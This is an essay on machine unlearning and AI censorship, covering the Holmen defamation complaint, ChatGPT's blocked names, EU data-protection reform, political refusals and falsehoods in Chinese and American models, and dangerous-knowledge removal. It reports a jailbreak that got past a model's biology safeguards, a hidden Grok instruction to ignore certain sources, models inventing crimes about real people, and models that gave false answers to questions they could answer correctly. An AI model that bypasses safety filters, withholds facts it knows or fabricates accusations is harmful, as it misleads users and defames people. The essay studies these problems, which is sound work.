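When it opened a consultation in July, Germany's federal data protection commissioner also stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim (BfDI, 2025). *Do LLMs store personal data*, a reply to Hamburg published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls storage the wrong question.

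Courts have reached different answers to a similar question in copyright law. In November 2025 the High Court in London found that the weights of Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because they did not store the photographs. A week later a Munich court ruled for GEMA, the German music rights society, against OpenAI. It held that the company's models contained copies of the lyrics to nine songs, because simple prompts made them reproduce the words. The two cases involved different models, evidence and laws, and neither was about privacy. But the Munich court's reasoning would help Daniel, because it treats a text as present in a model if ordinary users can get it out.

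### The complaint of Arve Hjalmar Holmen

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen from Trondheim, Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged seven and ten, had tried to kill a third and was serving the maximum sentence of 21 years. Nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime. But the answer correctly gave his home town and number of sons, and the age gap in the story was close to the real one. In *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, the BBC quotes his fear that some people "think that there is no smoke without fire".

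Holmen wrote to OpenAI and received a standard reply. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to the Norwegian data protection authority on his behalf. The complaint (noyb, 2025) relies on the GDPR's accuracy principle rather than Article 17. That principle obliges a company to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate personal data without delay. noyb wants the authority to make OpenAI delete the answer and "fine-tune" the model (train it further) until it gives accurate results about Holmen. It also asks for a temporary limit on the use of his data and suggests a fine. No decision appears to be public.

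It is unclear how the story arose. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* reports that noyb released a screenshot of the answer but not the rest of the conversation, in which Holmen had also asked about his brother. The Decoder tested ChatGPT and four rival chatbots but did not reproduce the claims. Noyb says that ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats was switched off and that other accounts could produce the same answer, but it has not published evidence for the second point.

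Holmen's case is harder than Dorian's because there is probably nothing to forget. The conviction never happened, and there is no sign that anyone had invented it before the model did. The model seems to have combined a few true details about him with the kind of story newspapers publish about family murders. A developer who wanted the model to unlearn the story would have no documents to put in the forget set. Retraining without the harmless pages that mention Holmen might leave the model with even less information about him, and it could invent something else.

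On this point the Hamburg position serves him almost as well as the EDPB's, because the harm is in the chatbot's answer and HmbBfDI accepts that people can demand the correction or erasure of such answers. But these demands are hard to meet in practice. noyb had already complained in 2024 about a date of birth that ChatGPT got wrong, and according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, OpenAI replied that it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts.

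ChatGPT no longer produces the murder story about Holmen. heise online repeats noyb's explanation that the chatbot now searches the web. The search protects Holmen as long as it runs and finds accurate information, but it does not show what the model would generate without it.

### What the EU's proposed changes would accept

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus*, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The part that postpones deadlines in the EU's AI Act has been in force since July 2026, but the part that would change the GDPR is not yet in force. On 21 October the member states' governments agreed on their position (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The German news site netzpolitik.org expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027 (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The institutions can only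 start negotiating after that, so in December 2026 Daniel and Holmen still depend on the existing regulation.

White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments rejected the narrower definition of personal data that the Commission had wanted. The narrower wording might have put more models outside the regulation. The governments did accept a new article stating that companies may use personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of a *legitimate interest*, without asking for consent. Many companies already rely on this ground. In May 2025 a higher regional court in Cologne accepted Meta's interest as legitimate in a preliminary ruling and refused to stop the company from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts.

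noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that the new article would make almost any use of personal data lawful as long as AI was involved, and Max Schrems, the group's founder, calls the result "digital expropriation". But KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) points out that a company relying on a legitimate interest would still have to weigh it against the interests of the people concerned. Both could be right, because a balancing test protects people only if regulators sometimes find against the company.

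Another provision matters more to someone who wants to be forgotten, because it covers sensitive data, such as health information, that ends up in a training set by accident. Under the Commission's wording, reproduced in CED (2026), a document of the Council of European Dentists, a company that finds such data in its training set or model must remove it. If removal would take "disproportionate effort", the company must instead stop the model from using the data in its answers and keep the data from third parties. The Commission's explanation, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, gives the example of data "memorised" in a model that the developer would have to re-engineer to remove them. KIberblick summarises the governments' version as allowing companies to block the data when deletion is technically impossible.

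This wording assumes that a model can hold a person's data, which HmbBfDI denies. It also accepts suppression as a substitute for removing the most sensitive information, though Aslam and colleagues do not count suppression as forgetting. The compromise is understandable, since retraining a large model over one medical detail would be absurd. But it would give developers little reason to look for better removal methods, because the worse existing methods are, the easier it is to show that removal would take disproportionate effort.

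According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the Commission had paired its proposal with an unconditional right to object to the use of one's data. The governments refer instead to the existing right to object in Article 21. noyb replies that people would have that right anyway and can use it only in specific cases. Either version does little for someone whose data a developer has already used in training, because an objection does not by itself change the weights of a finished model.

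### The names ChatGPT would not print

In late November 2024, people noticed that ChatGPT would not write the name "David Mayer". It stopped mid-answer and displayed an error message that it was unable to produce a response. Users soon found other names with the same effect, including Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

Some of these men had an obvious history with ChatGPT. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT said he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had helped to expose it. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment accusation against Turley, an American law professor, and cited a newspaper article that did not exist. Scorza sat on the board of the Italian data protection authority, which had temporarily forced ChatGPT offline in Italy. Neither Faber, a television journalist, nor Zittrain, the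 Harvard professor who had called the Costeja ruling a form of censorship, had a known quarrel with the company.

OpenAI told journalists that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" the name David Mayer, and restored the name within days. It added that ChatGPT may sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy. The company did not describe the tool, publish a list of names or explain how someone got onto it.

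Many users assumed the name referred to David Mayer de Rothschild, a British adventurer from the banking family, and that he had used his influence. He told the *Guardian* he had never contacted OpenAI. TechCrunch suggested the name might refer to another David Mayer, a theatre historian who died in 2023. A wanted man had used the historian's name as an alias, and the historian had spent years trying to clear up the confusion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether either man was involved.

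How we judge a block depends on the reason for it. If Hood asked for his, the filter protected a man the chatbot had defamed. If OpenAI blocked Turley to avoid a lawsuit he had not threatened, it suppressed information in its own interest, which is censorship by Messina's definition. In Mayer's case, OpenAI says it made a mistake. Users saw the same error message each time, so they could not tell these cases apart.

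The filter matched a string of letters, so it affected everyone called David Mayer. A teacher with a pupil of that name could not have used ChatGPT to sort the class list. Delisting is more precise because it removes only particular results for a name and leaves the rest, including pages about other people who share it.

The block kept true information from readers as well as false information. A student who asked what Zittrain thinks about the right to be forgotten would have got an error message instead of his argument that forgetting can amount to censorship. Turley objected in his article *Ghosted by ChatGPT* that the chatbot had defamed him and then deleted him. Before the block, a user might at least have seen the invented accusation next to his real work and become suspicious.

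The block also drew attention to the people it covered, much as the chiselled stone drew attention to Geta. It did not change the models' weights, and programmers using the same models through OpenAI's developer interface could get answers about David Mayer as usual.

### Removing data and controlling answers

Removing the offending material from the model, the obvious alternative to a crude filter, would not have solved the problem either. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, which Bogen, Cooper and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, explains that removing the influence of certain data and preventing certain answers are different goals, and that achieving one does not guarantee the other.

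Their argument depends on *generalisation*, a model's ability to produce things that no training passage contained. Some information is stated explicitly in the training data, so a developer can in principle find those passages and retrain the model without them. Other information is only implicit. A model can derive it by combining facts or applying a general pattern to a new case, so there is no set of passages a developer could remove to delete it.

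Suppose the developer carries out exact unlearning by retraining the model without the newspaper report that the bank repossessed the cobbler's house. The remaining data may still include a property register that shows a bank selling her house and an old directory that lists her there until the same year. A customer who asks the model why she moved might get the right answer, even though the new training data doesn't mention her debt.

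A model can also infer personal details from text that users give it. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave language models comments that 520 people had posted on the forum site Reddit, and asked for details such as the writers' location, age and income. The best model's first guess agreed with the researchers' labels about 85% of the time. A model can make such guesses from clues in the comments without having memorised anything about the writers, so deleting information about them from the training data would not have protected them.

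Suppression has to deal with such cases because it acts on the model's output, whatever its source. A good filter could block a deduction about the cobbler's debt or a made-up claim about Holmen's children. But suppression leaves the data's influence in the model, so Bogen and colleagues reject it as a replacement for removal.

Generalisation weakens the case for unlearning more for some facts than for others. Nobody can deduce a telephone number or an arbitrary lie about a gardener, so removing the source comes very close to removing the information. A person's approximate age or home region is much easier to deduce. Holmen's story had no source to remove. Unlearning therefore offers most to people in Dorian's position and almost nothing to people in Holmen's, although both would make the same complaint, that a chatbot falsely calls them criminals.

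### How much stays behind

For facts that do have a source, experiments can show how well removal works. Most of these experiments use approximate unlearning. They usually concern books, news articles or famous people, because researchers can only test whether a model has lost information if it clearly had that information before.

In *RWKU*, Zhuoran Jin and colleagues (2024) chose 200 famous people and tried to make models forget them, one at a time or in groups. They wrote more than 13,000 questions about these people and over 11,000 about closely related subjects that the models should still know. Methods that removed more about a person also tended to damage knowledge of the related subjects. Making a model forget many people at once was much harder than making it forget one, and could leave it unusable.

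In *MUSE*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, Weijia Shi and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on models with seven billion weights that had learned either the Harry Potter books or news articles. Most methods reduced how much of the texts the models could repeat and how well they could answer questions about them. Only one avoided leaving strong statistical signs of which texts the developer had removed. The models often got worse at other tasks, and none of the methods coped well with one request after another. That is a serious problem for any company that has to answer requests from the public, which arrive continually.

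Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues, at the same conference, measured what was left after unlearning books and news articles. They tested methods that include a safeguard for the model's general abilities, like the retain term in the formula for Dorian's case. Straight after unlearning, the models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose. After a routine modification that companies often make to finished models for unrelated reasons, the figure rose to 83%, even though nobody had given the models the texts again.

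According to the researchers, this happens because such methods change the weights only a little to protect general abilities, and a small change is easy to undo by accident. Larger changes would make the forgetting more durable but would destroy more legitimate knowledge. A developer therefore faces a tradeoff between permanently erasing Dorian's accusation and preserving the information about his gardening.

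Ordinary benchmarks may also understate what unlearning removes. Myeongseob Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, examined models that still did well on standard tests after unlearning. They built a system that searched for harmless questions, both close to the removed subject and far from it, that the original model could answer and the altered one could not. In the worst case, 98.7% of the questions it produced got irrelevant or nonsensical replies from the altered model. An ordinary user would meet far fewer failures, because the system was looking for them. The result still shows that a model can score well on a general test and have large gaps, so a developer who reports only the score does not know what else is missing.

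More durable removal does seem possible, but it takes a lot of computing power. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Bruce Lee and colleagues first suppressed a skill in a model and then trained a fresh, partly scrambled copy to imitate its answers. The copy learned the skills the first model still showed, but not the suppressed one. In tests on simple language and arithmetic tasks, the missing skill was about as hard to teach to the copy as to a model that had never had it. The method used 60–80% of the computing power that retraining would have needed. That could make sense for a whole category of material, but not for one man's request. The tests also involved broad skills in small models rather than facts about a private person.

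None of these experiments shows what would happen to someone like Dorian in a large commercial model. A few forum posts affect a model less than a series of bestselling novels, so their traces may be easier to remove, but they may also be harder to find and test. Results from small models can only give a rough idea of the risk.

### What a developer can promise a data subject

Given all this, a truthful answer to Daniel's request depends on what the developer actually did.

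| What the developer did | What it can truthfully say | What it cannot say |
|---|---|---|
| Added a filter | "Our chatbot will usually not mention this" | That the model no longer contains it |
| Adjusted the weights | "The model rarely produced this in our tests" | That nobody can bring it back |
| Retrained without the documents | "These documents had no influence on this version" | That this version can never state or deduce the same thing |

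Each of these statements applies only to a particular version and product. The developer can also say which of its products still use an older version and when it will withdraw them.

A developer can promise Daniel without reservation that it will remove the report of his trial from its training data, keep it out of the next model and tell him when that model will be released. It can also promise to test the current model by asking about him in many different ways, and to show him the results. For Holmen, the most useful promise would be that someone at the company will read his complaint and correct a false answer if it comes up again, with a web search or a filter if necessary. He would probably prefer that to a technical guarantee about the model's weights, which nobody could give him.

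Developers should say a person's data has been "erased" only if they have retrained the model without it or used a method that comes measurably close to retraining. If a developer added a filter and told Daniel "We have removed your data," that would be false, and he might stop telling new landlords about his conviction because he believed no AI system could bring it up. The EDPB's standard supports this restriction, since a company that says a model contains no personal data has to be able to show that the chance of getting any out is insignificant.

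### Who gains when removal is weak

The case for forgetting as protection depends on the information actually being removed. If most of it can return after a routine change to the model, a person who asked for removal has received much less protection than they think. Weak removal also makes unlearning less useful to censors. The finance minister who persuades a developer to make a model unlearn the story of his repossession cannot be sure that it is gone, and a journalist with the model's weights may be able to recover it.

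In practice, the same technical weakness harms Daniel more than it restrains the minister, partly because most people never try to recover anything. A voter who asks an ordinary chatbot about the minister learns nothing about the house, and does not go on to examine the weights. Roberts found that small obstacles are often enough for censorship, which suggests that even a poor method of removal would serve the minister well. It would also protect Daniel from casual enquirers, but his greatest danger may be one person with a grudge who is willing to make the effort.

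The other reason is that a recovered answer is poor evidence. HmbBfDI noted that only a comparison with the training data can show whether a model has memorised a statement or made it up, and ChatGPT's story about Holmen shows how convincing an invention can be. A newspaper could not report that the minister lost his house based only on a tampered model's answer. It would have to find the original report, and the answer would be at most a hint about where to look. But someone who wants to turn Daniel's neighbours against him could use the answer without confirming it.

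Outsiders can look for leftover information in a model's weights only if the developer has published them. If the company keeps the weights private, the public can't use the leftovers to recover what a censor removed, but the company and anyone who can compel it still can. A censor also has a better chance than Dorian of getting the strongest form of removal, which is retraining without the data. No developer will retrain a large model for one gardener, but one might leave a few thousand articles out of its next model if a government made that a condition of doing business.

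## Have AI models been made to suppress political information?

China requires companies to place political limits on what their chatbots say. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". They prohibit content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. According to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026), if a chatbot could influence public opinion, its developer must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before launch. The company must also screen out illegal content and retrain its models to prevent more of it. By November 2025, 611 AI services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS, a Central European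 institute that studies Asia.

The CAC audits these services and can fine companies or shut them down. Between April and July 2025 it ran a campaign against the misuse of AI. It reported afterwards that some companies had improved their blocking of politically sensitive and pornographic content, and that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using "questionable data sources".

The rules let companies decide how to comply. A company could keep material out of the training data, train the model to refuse, filter its answers or try to make it unlearn the material. Outsiders have to infer the method from how the models behave.

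### What the audits found

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American AI models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in 2023 and 2025. They took the topics from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked and events censored on Chinese social media. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan's model refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 3% of the time. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for OpenAI's GPT models.

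Chinese models might do worse because they are weaker or because their developers train them on different text. Pan and Xu checked this with 30 less sensitive questions, and the gap shrank considerably. Switching the language from Chinese to English also changed refusal rates much less than switching from a Chinese model to an American one. ChatGLM, which came out before the 2023 rules took effect, refused least, but its academic origins might also explain that. Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved that regulation caused the refusals.

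*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) found that refusals were only a small part of the censorship in DeepSeek-R1. R1 is a *reasoning model*, which writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, and the researchers could read both. They asked it in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed, and on 20 neutral topics, such as the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal. Of the sensitive topics, 12 produced an error message or a blank reply. For another 72, about 11%, R1's reasoning addressed the topic but its final answer contained none of the topic's key words. Neither happened with the neutral topics.

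The researchers also looked for subtler changes by giving R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and comparing the answer V3 wrote with R1's own. R1's answers more often lacked words such as "transparency", "objective" and "fact". On general issues, they also made more use of words such as "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. Qiu and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek both suppresses information and substitutes official language for it. The evidence of substitution is much weaker than the evidence of suppression, because "innovation" is also common in company reports all over the world. The researchers tested no other company's models, so their results cannot show how unusual DeepSeek is.

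In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (September 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues investigated what triggers a refusal. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Each request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place, and either supported or opposed the government. Some asked for help expressing an opinion, and others for help organising people. The requests about the three places were identical except for the place names and the word for the government. The table gives the share of English-language requests that the models refused.

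| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

When Liu and colleagues asked Kimi, a Chinese model, how to organise a petition in a Canadian city, it gave a detailed plan. When they changed the city to a Chinese one, it refused and pointed to official channels. A generally cautious model would have refused about as often regardless of the place.

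The Chinese models refused 60% of requests to help organise people and 33% of requests to help express an opinion. Even when the activity supported the government, organising raised refusals from 24% to 54%. This matches earlier research by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, who found that censors of Chinese social media tolerate much criticism but remove posts that could mobilise people.

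The models were less tolerant than those censors, refusing 42% of anti-government requests that involved no organising. This figure averages the requests about China, foreign democracies and invented places, so the share for China alone was probably much higher. To check whether the models had confused criticism with organising, Liu and colleagues asked them only to classify the requests. Three of the four Chinese models correctly labelled 95% of the purely critical ones. The models may be stricter because a government learns from the complaints it leaves online, whereas a company that fears a penalty has no reason to let any through.

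The study does not show that Chinese models are more restrictive about politics in every respect. On a separate set of harmful requests, the researchers compared how much more the Chinese models refused on political and non-political subjects. The difference was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when they left out two of the American models.

Counting refusals can also make a model look more open than it is, because some answers avoid helping without refusing outright. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, 23% of the answers to political requests did this, for example by sending the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a similar shift in Chinese models that handle images as well as text.

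### Withheld or never learned

When Pan and Xu asked one Chinese model about Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, it answered that he was a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Its developer may have trained it to avoid the truth, or its training data may have contained nothing about him and it made up an answer. Pan and Xu point out that decades of censorship have left gaps in the Chinese internet, and therefore in the text developers use to train their models. If those gaps led to the false answer, state censorship would have caused it without the developer suppressing anything.

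Researchers can tell the two explanations apart by checking whether a model produces the missing fact without being given it. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, did this with two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They chose 90 questions on 12 sensitive topics, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the banned religious movement Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. They compiled more than 1,500 relevant facts with the help of an uncensored American model and checked them with another.

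The Qwen3 models often gave false or evasive answers, but sometimes answered the same question correctly. This suggests they had learned the facts, because a model is unlikely to guess specific names and events by chance. The researchers then tried several ways of making the models more honest without giving them any information about the 12 topics. The smaller model's ten answers to each question originally contained 26% of the facts. After further training on unrelated examples of honesty, its answers contained 73%, so the additional facts must already have been in its weights.

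The models could also recognise many of their own falsehoods. When the researchers showed a model its own answers as if another model had written them, it judged their accuracy almost as well as the uncensored American model did. Two of the methods for drawing out the truth also worked on much larger Chinese models, including DeepSeek-R1.

The 26% figure does not measure how common censorship is, because Casademunt and colleagues picked questions that Qwen3 answered badly. No method removed all the false answers. The smaller model may have withheld the remaining 27% of the facts, or it may never have learned them. Researchers can show that a model learned a fact by recovering it, but failing to recover it does not show that the model never learned it.

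*Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (Sanchez, 2026) offers weaker evidence of withholding. Sanchez gave a Qwen3 model true statements about sensitive topics alongside false alternatives and measured the probability it assigned to each. The true statement received the higher probability for eight of nine neutrally worded facts but only one of five provocatively worded ones. Sanchez takes this as a sign of suppression. But this was a *base model*, one that the developer had not yet trained to behave as an assistant, so the cause may instead be that its training text contained few provocative statements of that kind.

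### Has any developer erased political knowledge?

The audits document suppression, in which a model refuses, gives a blank reply or avoids the subject. They also document substitution, in which it gives a false or slanted answer instead of the true one. Where researchers have tested for the missing facts, they have found many of them still in the model's weights.

There is no publicly documented case of political unlearning in the strict sense, in which a developer changes a trained model so that it no longer encodes a political fact. The closest known case is BaiChuan's decision to drop some of its data sources, which is exclusion rather than unlearning. The regulator spoke only of making the data compliant and legal and did not name the sources, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reason was political. China's requirement to retrain models could in principle include unlearning, but refusal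 training is easier and appears to satisfy the regulator.

The absence of known cases of erasure is not very reassuring, because a successful erasure would leave little for auditors to find. But censors may also have a practical reason not to erase information, since a model has to recognise a subject to avoid it reliably. A chatbot that had never learned about the Tiananmen massacre might translate or summarise a forbidden essay about it for anyone who pasted it in.

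If a developer thoroughly erased political knowledge from a model, making the model more honest would not restore it. Someone would have to teach it the facts again from sources that survived elsewhere. Erasure would also be much harder to prove than withholding. Casademunt and colleagues could show that the Qwen3 models were withholding facts because they recovered those facts from the models. If nothing could be recovered, the developer could say that the model had never encountered the subject. Current unlearning methods, however, rarely remove knowledge this thoroughly.

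### R1 1776

In February 2025 the American AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 retrained to answer questions that the original censored. The name refers to the year of the US Declaration of Independence. Perplexity could retrain the model because DeepSeek had published its weights. According to The Decoder, Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics, collected 40,000 user prompts in several languages that had led to censored answers, and trained the model on factual replies. On the model's page, *R1 1776*, Perplexity describes a test on more than 1,000 examples, judged by people and AI models, and reports that the model kept its mathematical and reasoning abilities.

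R1 1776 shows that another company can undo much of a model's political suppression without building a new model. It does not show how much DeepSeek-R1 had learned about the censored topics, because Perplexity supplied the answers, and some of R1 1776's information about Tiananmen may have come from them. Casademunt and colleagues, by contrast, gave their models no information about the topics.

Perplexity describes the model as unbiased, but it chose the topics and replies itself and has not said exactly where those answers came from, so readers cannot check its sources. Casademunt and colleagues also cite a study that found politically motivated refusals in supposedly "decensored" models. People in China, who are most affected by the original censorship, gain least from the new model because no company could legally offer it to the public there without meeting the same rules as DeepSeek.

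### American models and authoritarian governments

American models also seem to absorb some of the restrictions of authoritarian governments. The best evidence is *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a study by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content on its platforms. In March 2026 the board asked ten models, eight American and two from DeepSeek, for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. Five of these places, including China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, actively punish criticism of the authorities, while the other five, including the United States, Japan and Chile, do not.

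On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive countries and 14% of requests about the freer ones. The researchers sent the requests from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws apply. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused to make a flyer criticising the king of Thailand, citing Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping but fulfilled all five for a flyer against Donald Trump. It sometimes cited a rule against targeting any political leader when it refused, but did not apply that rule to Trump.

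Refusal rates varied widely between models. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% of requests about restrictive countries, the same share as DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused none, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter of requests about each group of countries.

The Oversight Board could not determine the cause. The models may have picked up the pattern from their training data, from safety training intended to protect protesters, or from deliberate restrictions. They did not generally favour repressive governments, and when they gave opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting freer ones. They were less likely to say there were good reasons to protest against restrictive governments, but they often cited the danger to protesters. Refusing to make a flyer is different from hiding a fact, and a user in Australia could still ask these models what Xi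 had done.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to training text in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, a study published in *Nature*. Osmonbekov (2026) summarises the results for *Fortune* in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*. The researchers examined Chinese state media in a public collection of training text. To test its effect on a model, they further trained Meta's Llama 2, whose original training data had contained little or none of it, on 6,400 examples of state-scripted news. The retrained model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80% of the time.

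The researchers could not repeat this experiment on commercial models, so they asked those models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. These models date from 2023 and 2024, but Messing, who co-wrote the study, has since found that newer models complete distinctive phrases from state media more often.

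State media can influence a model simply by publishing a great deal, which Roberts, who also co-wrote the *Nature* study, calls flooding. Censors, meanwhile, remove much of what would contradict state media. An American company may reproduce the gap they leave without anyone there intending to hide anything. Neither study shows that Beijing interfered with an American developer.

### The US order and Musk's plan

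Developers also face political pressure in the United States. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology. One of its examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and the American founders.

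In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts. The order covers only what the government buys, so a company can still sell any model to other customers. It does not require anyone to remove facts from a model, and no developer is publicly known to have done so because of it. Its vagueness could still cause harm, because a company that wants government contracts but does not know what an official will consider ideological has a reason to make its model avoid accurate statements about race or gender. Zittrain thought the right to be forgotten gave Google a similar incentive.

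Elon Musk proposed going much further in June 2025, when he announced that his company xAI would use its model Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors" and then train a new model on the result. A model trained this way would never have seen whatever xAI considered an error. Neither honesty training nor a project like R1 1776 could recover that material without an outside source.

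xAI has not shown that it trained a model on such a rewritten corpus. It did make smaller changes. In July 2025 it instructed Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well supported. Within days Grok was posting antisemitic remarks and praising Hitler, and the company deleted posts and apologised. In October it launched Grokipedia, an encyclopaedia written by AI, which took many of its early articles largely from Wikipedia.

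An earlier episode at xAI is a clearer case of political suppression. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it. Users found it easily because Grok would reveal its instructions when asked. If the company had filtered the same sources out of the training data instead, probably nobody outside would have noticed.

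### The objection that every developer chooses

Defenders of Chinese developers can reply that every company decides what its model will say by selecting the training text, rewarding some answers over others and writing the model's instructions. On this view, refusing to discuss Falun Gong is one editorial policy among many, and critics call it censorship because they dislike who set it.

The objection is strongest where the right answer is disputed. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in Chinese and English. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, scored the answers and failed any that used certain phrases associated with Beijing's position, such as "province of China", or did not acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max failed every question in both languages, while GPT-5.2 passed them all. Officials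 in Beijing would have reversed these marks. Some of the questions have a factual answer, such as who the president of Taiwan is, but a model that neutrally described both sides' claims to sovereignty could have failed others.

Much of the evidence about Chinese models does not depend on the auditors' politics. Kimi helped with a petition in Canada but refused to help with the same petition in China. The Qwen3 models gave false answers to questions they could also answer correctly, whereas an editor who leaves out a subject for lack of space does not normally print a falsehood in its place.

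It also matters whether people can use another chatbot. An American who distrusts Grok can ask Claude or Gemini the same question, which is worth doing because the Oversight Board found large differences between models. In China, which began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, every chatbot that may legally serve the public must follow the same political rules. Competition offers less protection against flooding, because rival companies train on much of the same text. In the *Nature* study, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic tended to favour Beijing when questioned in Chinese, so a user who compared the two might have taken their agreement as confirmation.

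## Is it censorship to remove dangerous knowledge from a model?

A chatbot that refuses to help with a peaceful petition protects only the government. Refusing to explain how a flu virus could spread through the air is easier to defend, but people with good intentions ask about that too. Suppose that Leila, a virologist at a small public laboratory, tests samples from poultry markets for H5N1 bird flu. She wants a list of the mutations that would suggest the virus is adapting to mammals, so that she can raise the alarm early, but someone hoping to start a pandemic would want the same list.

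Knowledge like this is *dual-use*, meaning people can use it for great good or great harm. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, gives two medical examples. Researchers developing a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen they want to stop, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from toxins in snake venom. In computer security, the engineer who repairs a flaw and the criminal who exploits it both have to understand it.

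A developer that makes a model forget dangerous knowledge is deliberately keeping information from people because of its content. Under a neutral definition that is censorship, but it may still be right, depending on how much the removal improves safety and what people like Leila lose by it.

### The case for removal

Much of what an attacker would need is already in print. The worry is that a model makes this information far easier to use, because it can gather facts scattered over thousands of papers, explain them to a beginner and suggest why an experiment failed. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, feared that such help would lead more people to attempt a biological weapon, and that coding assistants would do the same for cyberattacks. Constantin reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found in its own tests that Fable 5 could give a would-be bioweapon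 maker "significant uplift".

Developers mostly handle dangerous knowledge through suppression, and users look for *jailbreaks*, prompts that get past the safeguards. Soon after Fable 5 came out in June 2026, a jailbreak led the US government to impose export controls on it. According to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), the model returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. A different technique could still get past the safeguards.

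A jailbroken model can reveal only what it has learned, so removing dangerous knowledge should still protect people when other safeguards fail. This matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, since users can train them to stop refusing harmful requests.

Removal may deter some attackers even while the papers remain in the library, although critics call it pointless in that case. It relies on friction, as the Chinese censors Roberts describes did, and a small obstacle may be enough to stop an attacker who doesn't know where to look. It would do much less to stop a group with trained biologists. Leila is also a trained biologist, so she would lose less than a student, although she may lose a good deal if her laboratory cannot afford the journals.

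### The WMDP benchmark

To test removal, researchers first needed a way to measure dangerous knowledge without publishing any. Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 building the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry (3,668 in a later version). The questions cover topics close to the dangerous knowledge, such as general techniques someone would have to learn first. Experts checked each question and took out sensitive ones. The team kept 122 sensitive biology questions private, and models scored about as well on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable substitute.

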